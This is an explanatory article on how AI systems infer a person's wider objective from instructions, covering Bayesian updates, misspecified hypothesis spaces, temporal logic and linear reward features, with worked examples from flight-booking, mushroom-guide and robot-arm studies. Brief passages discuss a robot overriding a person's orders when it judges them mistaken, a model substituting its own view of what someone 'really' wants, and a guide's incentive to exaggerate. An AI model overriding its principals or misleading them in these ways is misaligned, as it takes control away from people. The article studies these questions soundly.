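# What an instruction is taken to be about: reward features, temporal logic and programs as hypothesis spaces for inferred objectives

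## How an instruction becomes evidence about an objective

A person who gives a machine an instruction says what it should do now, but their words are also evidence of what they want more generally. Researchers in robotics, linguistics and artificial intelligence have built systems that try to infer this wider objective, usually with Bayesian inference, a method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The system starts with a set of objectives the person might have, estimates how likely someone with each objective would have been to use those words, and updates the probability of each objective to match. A designer has to choose the set beforehand, and the system cannot infer an objective outside it. Designers have represented these objectives in very different ways, including as weights on measured properties such as price, formulas about the order of events, lists of goals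 and small programs.

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Water the plants, then lock the door, and stay off the rug." A robot that only follows instructions turns the sentence into movements, and tomorrow it has no guidance unless someone speaks to it again. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) contrasts instruction following, which maps words to actions in one setting, with inferring an objective, which lets a system choose well in settings the speaker never mentioned. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, similarly requires the company's models to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions and values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning about the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what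 someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal argument for inferring a person's objective rather than always obeying their orders. The robot in the paper takes orders from a person who knows the objective but sometimes gives a poor order. If the robot picks the action that is best on average, given what it has learned from the orders so far, it does at least as well in expectation as a robot that always obeys, because obeying is one of its options. It eventually does better unless the person never errs. The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. When the model lacks something the person cares about, always obeying can be better.

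### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes everything relevant at one moment, including where the robot stands, which plants are dry, and whether its wheels are wet. An *action* is what the robot does in one step, such as rolling forward or turning a key. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot may meet.

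Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, usually writes the objective as a *Markov reward*, a number for each step that depends only on that step and not on earlier ones. The system's task is to maximize the total. Suppose a robot crossing a room loses one point for each step and five more for each step on the rug. The short route takes six steps, two of them on the rug, and scores −16. The route around the rug takes ten steps and scores −10, so the robot goes around. Without the rug penalty, it would take the short route, which would score −6. A designer could also penalize stepping on the rug only when the wheels are wet, because the state records whether they are. But if nothing in the present step shows that the robot rolled through a puddle a minute ago, a Markov reward cannot penalize it for that.

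Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of several notations for goals. On their account, reward numbers get their meaning from the ordering of policies they produce, from better to worse, so a number like 7 means nothing alone. Other notations in their survey include formulas of temporal logic, reward machines (automata that track progress and output reward) and programs that score behaviour. The *hypothesis space* of an inference method is the set of objectives, in whatever notation, to which the method assigns nonzero probability.

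### Bayes' rule for an instruction

Write θ for an objective, u for what the person said and c for the context in which they said it. Then

P(θ | u, c) ∝ P(u | θ, c) × P(θ | c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to": multiply the two terms on the right for every objective, then divide by the sum so that the results add up to one. The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of the objective after the evidence.

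The calculation starts with a *prior* over the hypothesis space, P(θ | c), which is the probability of each objective θ in context c before anyone spoke. It also uses a model of how people speak, P(u | θ, c), which is the probability that someone with objective θ would choose the words u in that context. The evidence is the words together with the context. Lin and colleagues apply Bayes' rule again after each utterance, using the old posterior as the new prior.

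The following example of an update uses invented numbers. The owner says "stay off the rug", and the robot's designer has allowed for three objectives: the owner wants the rug clean, wants it untouched in all circumstances, or wants the chores done fast. On Monday the robot has just watered the plants and its wheels are wet. Owners with either of the first two objectives are equally likely to give the instruction. An owner who wants speed would seldom give it, but might because a rug can slow a robot down. On Tuesday the wheels are dry, and the owner gives the same instruction.

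| Objective | Prior | Chance of the words, wet wheels | After Monday | Chance of the words, dry wheels | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Untouched rug | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Fast chores | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Monday's products are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.03, which sum to 0.38, and 0.25 divided by 0.38 gives the 0.66. Tuesday's words are identical, but they are much stronger evidence, because someone who cares only about dirt has little reason to say them to a robot with dry wheels.

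Suppose the designer left out the owner's true objective. A dog sleeps on the rug, and the owner wants the robot to leave the dog alone. This objective has a prior of zero. Even if such an owner would say "stay off the rug" nine times in ten, a higher probability than any objective in the table gives it, the posterior is zero on Monday and every day after, because zero times 0.9 is zero. The probabilities of the objectives inside the space must still sum to one. After two more dry days with the same instruction, "untouched rug" has a probability of 0.995.

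That number only measures how well "untouched rug" does against its two listed rivals. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that even methods that carefully track their uncertainty estimate which hypothesis might be correct, not whether any of them is. The evidence doesn't have to look odd, either. By the fourth day the robot's model gives the owner's words a probability of about 0.48 before the owner says them, so the numbers would give no one a reason to look for a dog. When the dog then moves to the hallway, the robot makes a wide detour round the empty rug and drives into the dog.

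Statisticians commonly advise keeping a little prior probability on anything short of a logical impossibility, because enough evidence can raise even a tiny probability. Milli and colleagues rely on a similar result, that the posterior mean converges to the true objective if the prior gave that objective some weight. But the advice helps only with objectives the designer can write down. If the robot's states don't include a dog, its notation can't express an objective about the dog, so the designer can't assign one even a small probability.

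### Missing, indistinguishable or too costly to find

The dog is a case of *misspecification*: the true objective, or the true way people express it, lies outside the model. Sometimes a designer can detect misspecification from the orders themselves. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a robot assumes that the objective is a weighted sum of two measured properties, and its three possible actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. Whatever the weights, the middle action is never the single best, so if the person orders it, the robot treats the order as a human error and does something else. A designer who sees many such refusals might suspect that the model is missing a property. In both cases, fixing the problem requires a new hypothesis, which more instructions of the same kind will not supply.

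Even if the hypothesis space contains the true objective, there may be no amount of evidence that could single it out. This is a failure of *identifiability*. In the table, "clean rug" and "untouched rug" are equally likely to produce the words when the wheels are wet. If the wheels were wet every day, a thousand repetitions of the instruction would leave their probability ratio at the prior's 5 to 2. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows the same problem in a small grid world that also contains a rug, where the evidence is a person's choice between two paths and involves no language. Because both paths end at the goal, the choice rules out objectives that reward being on the rug but gives the robot no information about how much reaching the goal matters.

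Some of these ties are harmless. Rewards that differ only in their unit or zero point can order all policies identically, and on Abel and Ho's account they then mean the same thing. A tie is a problem when the objectives agree in every context so far but differ in the next one. Evidence from a different context breaks such a tie, as the dry wheels did on Tuesday.

Inference can also fail because the computer never reaches the right objective, even though the objective is in the space and the evidence favours it. If an objective can include or leave out each of twenty yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,048,576 possible objectives, and a language of programs sets no upper limit on the number. For each candidate, the system has to work out what a person with that objective would say, which may mean planning what such a person would want done. Jeon and colleagues call the exact calculation "often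 intractable" and note that researchers approximate it or settle for the single best-fitting reward. If a search tries ten thousand candidates and misses the right one, the robot behaves just as it would if the designer had left that objective out of the space, but a longer or better search can fix this failure.

These three problems are easy to confuse from the outside, since each ends with a robot doing something its owner did not want. Reducing one can also worsen the others. Adding hypotheses makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but it also adds alternatives that could be mistaken for the true one and candidates to search through.

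### How people choose what to do and say

The chances of speaking in the table were made up, but a working system needs a model of human choice to supply them. The most common is *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* choice, in which people pick better options more often but don't always pick the best. The probability of an option is exp(β × its reward), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. Suppose two options have rewards 2 and 1. At β = 0 the person chooses between them at random, at β = 1 they choose the better one 73% of the time, and at β = 3 they choose it 95% of the time. (Milli and colleagues divide by β where others multiply, so in their paper a high β means a more random person.) Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best reward and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin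 gives a smaller β. They extend the formula to language with a *grounding function*, which maps a sentence to the trajectories that would satisfy it. A sentence has no reward of its own, so the formula uses the average reward of those trajectories.

People also choose words in order to be understood, so a *pragmatic listener* interprets an utterance by considering why a speaker with a given objective would have chosen it over the alternatives. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, describe the standard construction, the Rational Speech Acts framework, which has three layers. A literal listener rules out only what the words exclude. A speaker chooses words, noisily, according to how well they would lead the literal listener to the truth. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to that model of the speaker. In their example, Alice says she ate some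 of the cookies. Suppose there were three and she ate at least one. The literal listener, hearing "some", gives one, two and three a probability of one third each. But if Alice had eaten all three, she could have said "all", which is more informative. With the speaker's rationality parameter β set to 1, she would say "all" three quarters of the time and "some" one quarter. If she had eaten one or two, "some" would be her only true option. Starting from equal priors, the pragmatic listener therefore gives a probability of one in nine that she ate all three. The same calculation, applied to possible objectives instead of cookie counts, infers what a person wants from what they say.

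All of this depends on the speaker choosing words as the model assumes. Sumers and colleagues note that a listener who is wrong about how Alice talks will be wrong about the cookies. The listener's prior matters too. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that the same message can be clear to a listener whose prior strongly favours one reading and ambiguous to another listener. Current language models readily draw pragmatic inferences, and some are slow to give them up. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) used a building task with incomplete instructions to test what models did once feedback suggested that the speaker was not choosing words so carefully. Claude kept to the pragmatic reading in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some human participants kept that reading with less confidence, and others began to guess.

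It is less clear how much damage a slightly wrong model of people can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), which studies inference from demonstrations, proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the inferred rewards improved consistently as the model came closer to real behaviour. Because the theorem only shows what is possible, the experiments are probably the better guide to what usually happens, at least for the biases and environments they covered.

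### Conditions on how events unfold

Much of what people ask for concerns order and persistence, such as "do this before that" or "never go there". *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a formal language for such conditions. Its formulas are built from *atomic propositions*, basic true-or-false statements about one moment, such as "the door is locked". A *labelling function* maps each state to the propositions that are true in it. Applying this function along a trajectory gives a trace, a list of what was true at each step. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so a designer can use formulas as the hypotheses in Bayes' rule, with a prior over formulas in place of a prior over rewards.

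Four of the operators are temporal. The definitions below follow Quartey's *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), and the coloured regions come from *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a system that turns English requirements into robot controllers. The sign ¬ means "not".

- **F** (eventually): F blue means that the robot is in the blue region now or at some later step.
- **G** (always): G ¬purple means that the robot never enters the purple region.
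- **X** (next): X green means that the robot is in the green region at the next step.
- **U** (until): blue U brown means that the robot stays in the blue region until it reaches the brown one, and that it does reach it.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) takes only X ("next") and U ("until") as basic temporal operators and derives F ("eventually") and G ("always") from them. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p".

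The operators are defined over steps rather than seconds, and their combinations can surprise an English speaker. Quartey uses the formula F(kitchen ∧ F fridge), where ∧ means "and". It requires a kitchen visit with a fridge visit at that same step or later, although it looks like "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". A robot standing at a fridge inside the kitchen therefore satisfies it at once. The formula also allows any number of fridge visits beforehand.

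Standard LTL describes infinite traces, which suit programs that run indefinitely better than they suit housework. However long a robot's record is, it cannot show that a condition will always hold. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots that handle objects, uses a version of LTL for finite traces, in which "always" means throughout the record and "eventually" means at some point before it ends. Someone must then decide where the record ends, which the instruction may leave open. The owner who wanted the plants watered, the door locked and the rug left alone did not say whether the robot may cross the rug once the door is locked.

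## Weights on features: booking flights and picking mushrooms

Many systems represent an objective as a list of weights. The designer chooses some *reward features*, which are measured properties of an outcome such as price or distance, and the reward is their weighted sum:

r(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is an outcome or a trajectory, φ₁(ξ) to φₙ(ξ) are its features, and θ₁ to θₙ are the weights. The features stay fixed, so the hypothesis space is the set of weight lists the designer allows. Inferring an objective means working out how much the person cares about each feature.

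For the household robot, the features might be the number of plants watered, whether the door is locked at the end (1 or 0), and the number of steps on the rug. "Water the plants, then lock the door, and stay off the rug" is evidence that the first two weights are positive and the third is negative. Suppose the weights are 3, 4 and −2, and the robot can reach one of the two plants only by taking a step on the rug. Watering both plants and locking the door scores 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. Leaving that plant dry scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the robot steps on the rug. In a weighted sum, a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a prohibition. The features also fail to capture the word "then", since none of them depends on order.

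Designers accept such limits partly because linear rewards are easy to work with. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that linearity keeps the computation feasible and that the designer can build any nonlinearity into the features. If a passenger minds a four-hour layover far more than twice as much as a two-hour one, the designer can use the square of the layover's length as a feature. People can also read a list of weights and see roughly what behavior they will produce.

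### Booking flights

Lin and colleagues' paper opens with an example in which a customer tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and the flight is expensive. An assistant that considered only the flight might conclude that the customer likes JetBlue, high prices, or both. But the customer called it the JetBlue flight rather than the expensive one, which suggests that the airline mattered more to them.

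To capture this, the researchers assume that people choose words for two purposes. One is to get the right flight now, and the other is to describe what they like in general. Suppose the customer has a flight ξ in mind. With probability α their words serve to pick out that flight, and with probability 1 − α they describe the customer's taste, whatever flights are on offer. The listener doesn't know which flight the customer has in mind, so it sums over all of them:

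P(u | θ, c) = Σ P(ξ | θ, c) × [α P(u | ξ, c) + (1 − α) P(u | θ)]

The second term in the brackets doesn't depend on the flight, and the probabilities of the flights add up to one, so that term comes out of the sum unchanged. This leaves

P(u | θ, c) = α × P_action(u | θ, c) + (1 − α) × P(u | θ)

where P_action is the sum of P(u | ξ, c) × P(ξ | θ, c) over the flights. Bayes' rule then turns this model of the speaker into a posterior over the weights.

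For P(ξ | θ, c), Lin and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula with β set to infinity, which assumes the customer always has the best flight in mind. P(u | ξ, c) is higher when an ordinary instruction-following model, given u, would choose ξ. A second trained model supplies P(u | θ), the probability that someone with weights θ would describe their taste in the words u.

In this invented example, the assistant can offer a JetBlue flight at $400 or a Delta flight at $150. Each flight has two features, "JetBlue" and "expensive", each 1 or 0. Four kinds of customer are equally likely. Someone picking out the $400 flight is equally likely to call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". The table shows the probability of the words "the JetBlue flight" for each purpose, and the posterior with and without the second purpose.

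| Customer likes | Weights (JetBlue, expensive) | Words, to pick out a flight | Words, to describe taste | Posterior, α = 1 | Posterior, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Expensive flights | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| JetBlue, and low prices a little | 1, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Low prices | 0, −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |

With α = 1, the first three customers remain tied, because all of them would want the JetBlue flight. The average weight on "expensive" is +0.17, so if next week's choice is between two JetBlue flights, the assistant books the more expensive one. With α = 0.5, that average is −0.02. The assistant has inferred that the customer likes JetBlue but has inferred almost nothing about price, which seems about right after one short sentence.

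Lin and colleagues built a game called FLIGHTPREF to test the model with real language. They paired crowdworkers, one as customer and one as assistant, and gave the customer invented preferences, with a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of eight features, which allows 390,625 possible rewards. In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. In each of five further rounds, with new flights, the assistant could either guess the customer's favourite or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100 and asking for another description lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

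The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some utterances described a single flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), others expressed a preference ("anything but american"), and many did some of both ("one stop that is short"). The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation, so the results come from pairs who understood each other unusually well.

They then put the model in the assistant's place. After each round's utterance, the model updated its posterior and used the average weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 randomly generated sets of three. Its accuracy is the share of sets in which it chose the flight that the customer's true weights rank first.

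| Method | Accuracy on unseen sets of flights |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| Oracle that knows one weight | 43.0% |
| Oracle that knows two weights | 51.5% |
| Action-only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Full model (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Oracle that knows three weights | 60.2% |
| Oracle that switches between action-only and reward-only | 62.9% |
| Oracle that knows four weights | 64.7% |

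An *oracle* here is a method with information that no real assistant would have. Some oracles are given the true weights of a few randomly chosen features and treat all values of the other weights as equally likely. By this measure, one to six sentences from a customer were nearly as useful as knowing three of the eight weights exactly.

Most of the gain over the action-only model comes from treating the words as a description of the customer's preferences. Adding the evidence from the flight brings another 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Comparing the words with other things the customer could have said has a larger effect. Accuracy fell to 53.6% and 52.7% in two variants that mapped words directly to weights, without modeling how a speaker chooses among utterances.

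A customer's words help most early in a game, and their chosen flights help more later. The first sentence tends to mention whatever the customer feels most strongly about, such as an airline they can't stand, which is very informative when the assistant knows nothing. The chosen flight is weaker evidence at that point, because many different weights would pick the same one out of three. Later, customers tend to repeat themselves and may well complain about the same airline in their fifth sentence, but each flight they choose still adds a new comparison across all eight features. The full model had a statistically significant advantage over the reward-only model only once it had five or more utterances.

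Utterances also differ in how much they reveal about the speaker's preferences. Lin and colleagues call those that reveal a lot *farsighted* and those that do little more than identify a flight *nearsighted*. The reward-only model had its largest advantage on farsighted utterances such as "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!", and the action-only model had its largest on "the cheaper the better". The latter reads like a statement of taste, but it covers only one of the eight features, while the flight it picks out is evidence about all of them.

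The switching oracle in the table measures how much telling the two kinds apart would help. In each round it uses whichever of the action-only and reward-only models proves more accurate, and it scores 3.8 points more than a model with α fixed at one half. A real assistant would have to choose without knowing which model was more accurate. For example, someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may be fond of JetBlue, or may just be identifying the only cheap JetBlue flight on the screen.

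Some of the remaining error comes from misreading the customer's words. The instruction-following component identified the right flight only 74% of the time, and when it was wrong, the full model inferred the customer's preferences from a flight they did not want. After six observations, the full model led the reward-only model by about two points, or six if those updates were skipped. The component used BERT, an early language model, and a current model would probably misread far fewer sentences. Letting the customer click on the flight would also solve this problem.

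### Picking mushrooms

Lin and colleagues used the same α for every customer and every sentence. Sumers and colleagues instead relate the choice of words to how long the listener will have to act alone. In their setting, a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms. Each of the nine kinds of mushroom combines one of three colours with one of three textures, and its reward is the sum of its two feature values. Green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth 0. A tourist visits patches of three different mushrooms and picks one from each patch. Across the 84 possible patches, the average reward is 0 for picking at random and 1.75 for always picking the best mushroom.

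The guide can give an *instruction* or a *description*. An instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", is a *partial policy* that specifies what to do only where that mushroom grows. A tourist who takes it literally picks at random in the other patches. A description gives the value of one feature, as in "green is +2". A literal tourist rules out all weights that conflict with it, stays uncertain about the other features, and picks, with some noise, the mushroom that now looks best.

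Which is more useful depends on the *horizon* H, the number of patches the tourist will visit on the strength of the advice. The guide can see only the first patch, so the value of an utterance is

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the expected reward in the visible patch and U_future is the average over all patches. Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The paper's formulas then give these values:

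| The guide's words | This patch | Average patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

If the tourist visits only one patch, the instruction is best. If one more patch follows, explaining that spots are good is slightly better. If three more follow, the guide should talk about green, even though no green mushroom is in sight and the tourist will do badly in the first patch. Sumers and colleagues found a similar shift when they simulated a nearly optimal guide.

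Descriptions do better than instructions at long horizons because they apply more often. Any one kind of mushroom grows in only a third of the patches, so even the best instruction, to take the spotted green one, averages 0.75. A description of green mushrooms applies in the 64 of 84 patches where one grows. The gap narrows somewhat when patches are larger, because an instruction can always identify the best mushroom, which one feature often can't do.

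A pragmatic listener reverses this reasoning to work out the weights behind the guide's advice. (The researchers compare this to inverse reward design, which treats a reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about the one they meant.) Usually the listener won't know what horizon the guide had in mind, so it considers several and sums over them:

P(θ | u, c) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(u | θ, c, H) × P(H)

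An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the listener draws only cautious conclusions about other patches, while a description makes a long horizon more likely and supports broader conclusions. The horizon plays much the same role as α in the flight model, with H = 1 corresponding to α = 1 and a very long horizon to α = 0. However, the flight model's speaker pursues only one purpose with each sentence, while the mushroom guide looks for a sentence that serves both.

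The researchers recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances. Every tourist's itinerary included one visible patch and zero, one or three unseen ones, so the horizon H was 1, 2 or 4. The guides chose each utterance from drop-down menus with nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and never learned how the tourists fared. They mostly gave instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at the longer horizons, as the theory predicts, and more than nine in ten guides used both.

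Sumers and colleagues then gave these utterances to different listeners and measured the average reward per pick across all patches. In a second test, the listeners also learned from their own picks, and the researchers measured *regret*, the reward lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

| Listener | Average reward from one utterance | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
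| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Surprisingly, the listener that had to infer the horizon did slightly better on reward than the one that knew it. The researchers explain that people did not follow the theory exactly, so a guide with one tourist and one patch sometimes spoke as if for a longer trip. I wouldn't make much of a difference of 0.01, especially as the order reverses for regret. The more useful result is that a listener does about as well inferring the horizon as knowing it, but much worse when it wrongly assumes a short one.

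The pragmatic listener that inferred H beat a literal listener only on instructions, earning 0.42 more per pick after an instruction and 0.07 less after a description. It did worse on descriptions because it allowed for exaggeration, while the participants almost always told the truth. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward has a reason to exaggerate. In the patch above, the false claim "spotted is +2" is worth 0.81 at H = 2, against 0.67 for the truth, because it makes a noisy tourist's picks less random. By these figures, a listener that took descriptions literally and reasoned pragmatically only about instructions would have averaged just under 0.98.

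Obeying instructions literally also did lasting harm in the second test. People named something other than the best kind of mushroom in 57% of their instructions, usually because the best kind was not in the patch. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms must keep taking them, even after its own experience suggests that spotted green ones are better.

### Preferences that nobody handed out

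Both experiments gave participants a linear reward and asked them to communicate it. Lin and colleagues told their customers to pretend that the "fake" preferences were their own. Sumers and colleagues quizzed their guides on the value of every feature and ended the session for anyone who failed. The true objective was therefore always in the hypothesis space, and in FLIGHTPREF even the prior was correct, because the researchers drew the weights uniformly at random. The experiments did test the models of speech to some extent, as the honest mushroom guides show, but they could not test what happens when the objective itself is misspecified, for example because a traveller has a firm budget and doesn't care about price below it.

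Both teams acknowledge this. Lin and colleagues list real preferences and more complex rewards as future work, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that plain instruction following may be better when preferences depend on history.

The closest check with real preferences uses only choices as evidence, with no descriptive language. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the flight task to four features and 624 possible customers, few enough for exact Bayesian inference. After watching a simulated customer choose five times, the Bayesian assistant predicted new choices with 81% accuracy. Language models without special training reached 37% to 58%, though these were models from 2025 or earlier. Three small models that the researchers trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant reached 68% to 76%.

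Qiu and colleagues then asked 500 people to state their own preferences on each feature and to choose among realistic sets of flights. Every method did much worse, including the exact Bayesian one, because people's choices did not always fit the preferences they had just stated. Some of this mismatch is surely due to inattention, and some may arise because people's preferences don't reduce to a weight on each of four features. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The imitators did better than the exact Bayesian assistant with these customers, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the imitators' tolerance of noise. The untrained language models also did well from the first round, apparently because most people like cheap flights and the models' priors already reflected that. A uniform prior, which was correct in FLIGHTPREF, leaves out such knowledge.

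### Weights from current language models

In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model reads a sentence such as "drive as fast as possible without going off track" and sets the weights of a linear reward with fixed features. A driving agent trains on that reward, and the language model is given statistics on how it drove and revises the weights. The process runs for five rounds. It produces one list of weights and no posterior, so it doesn't record which other objectives would have fitted the sentence equally well.

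It may also be better to have the language model label preferences than to ask it for the reward directly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compared asking for the reward with having the model label preferences according to a written objective and then fitting a reward to those labels. Using labels gave rewards closer to the true one in nearly all settings, with one traffic task an exception, but required many more calls to the model.

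Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, keep the Bayesian update and use a language model inside it. Their user rides in a simulated car, and can turn the wheel and speak at the same time. A push on the wheel is precise but ambiguous, since steering away from a traffic cone also moves the car out of its lane and perhaps nearer a puddle. GPT-4o reads the words, along with the change in each feature that the push caused, and returns three things for each feature: whether the user was talking about it, how far its weight should move (μ), and how confident it is. The update for each weight is

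θ_new = θ_old + (σ² × Δφ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

where Δφ is the change in the feature due to the push. High confidence makes σ² small. Λ is about 1 for a feature the user was talking about and enormous for any other, whose weight therefore barely moves. Suppose the push raised the cone-distance feature by 0.4 and GPT-4o proposes μ = 2. With σ² = 0.01, the weight rises by 1.98, nearly all of it from the words. With σ² = 100, it rises by 0.42, nearly all of it from the push.

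Abi Nader and colleagues skip the hardest part of Lin and colleagues' model, which is specifying how likely a person is to utter a given sentence. They consider this infeasible for free-form language, so they treat GPT-4o's proposal as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. In a simulated road scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the weights was 0.08, against 0.59 for learning from pushes alone. With three lanes and another car, the gap narrowed to 0.35 against 0.45. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 with the vaguer "Be careful", both well below the 0.51 for pushes alone.

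With fifteen non-expert drivers, combining words and pushes gave significantly lower error than either alone. In simulation, words had been enough as long as GPT-4o also knew what the push had changed. The results differed because real people said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to none of the car's six features. These participants had also first watched the driving they were supposed to teach, so the study measures how well people can convey an objective they are given. It does not show how well the features would fit the participants' own objectives.

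The update also relies on GPT-4o's proposals being right on average. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, give some reason to doubt that. They gave six language models a description of someone's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms: the most the person would pay for one item, and the price change that would make the person indifferent between two. If the person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, the price change should be $100. The two kinds of answer disagreed by large amounts, and averaging over repeated calls did not remove the disagreement. Ford and colleagues let each item have any value, so the disagreement doesn't come from assuming a linear reward, which is more restrictive and can't fit the answers any better. They did not test driving weights, but when a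 system asks a language model for numbers, the result probably depends on how the question is phrased.

Other recent systems relax the fixed list of features. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, infer an investor's preferences through conversation. They approximate the full posterior with 200 guesses at the investor's weights, each assigned a probability. Claude Opus 4.7 scores each free-text remark against every dimension of preference, such as tolerance for risk, and the scores shift probability among the guesses. If a remark fits no dimension, the system can propose a new one, but only one built from properties it already measures for each portfolio. It also keeps separate rules for preferences that weights can't express. A hard rule disqualifies any portfolio that breaks it, however well the portfolio scores otherwise, which is closer to what most people mean by "stay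 off the rug". So far Tiwari and colleagues have tested the system only on simulated investors. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, using spoken corrections to revise the features as well as the weights.

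## When the feature that matters is missing: a robot arm and a table

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who shares a kitchen with a robot arm. The arm carries cups too high for her liking, so she pushes it down towards the table. The robot's features don't include distance to the table, so no set of weights on them can express what she wants. Throughout the paper, the robot learns only from people pushing the arm or guiding it by hand, not from speech.

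### How a push ends up on the wrong feature

Bobu and colleagues write the objective as a cost, which the robot tries to keep low, so a positive weight is a penalty. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push and compares the features of the two trajectories. The usual update is

θ_new = θ_old − α × (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

where Φ is the list of feature totals along a trajectory and α sets the size of the step. If the push lowers a feature, the penalty on that feature goes up.

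The update above is a simplified form of Bayes' rule. If the person is noisily rational, the log-probability of the push is roughly −θ · ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the change in the features. A Gaussian prior centered on the old weights adds −|θ − θ_old|² / 2α. The sum is highest at θ = θ_old − αΔΦ, which is the update.

The update can only change weights the robot already has. If pushing the arm down also swings it slightly away from a laptop, the penalty for being near the laptop rises, and the robot starts to detour around laptops while still carrying the cup too high.

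Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the same error with a different missing feature. Their robot had distance to the table as a feature but not the angle of the cup. When a person turned the cup upright, the robot instead changed the weight it gave to table distance, and its path began to oscillate. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, the 2018 version of this work, gives an example in which a woman pushes the arm away from her body and the robot learns to move closer to the table.

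### Inferring β along with the weights

The remedy uses β, the number in the Boltzmann formula that sets how reliably people choose better options. Most systems fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as unknown and infer it together with the weights:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β × C(u; θ)) / Σ exp(−β × C(u′; θ))

P(θ, β | u) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

Here u is the push, C(u; θ) is the cost of the trajectory it produces plus the person's effort, and the sum runs over every push u′ the person could have made.

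Differentiating the logarithm of the first formula with respect to β, with θ held fixed, shows what β measures. The derivative is the model's average cost at that β minus the cost of the actual push, so the best-fitting β makes the two equal. At β = 0 the model's pushes are random, and their average cost falls as β rises. A push with a much lower cost than a random one therefore gives a high β, and a push that is no better than random gives a β of zero.

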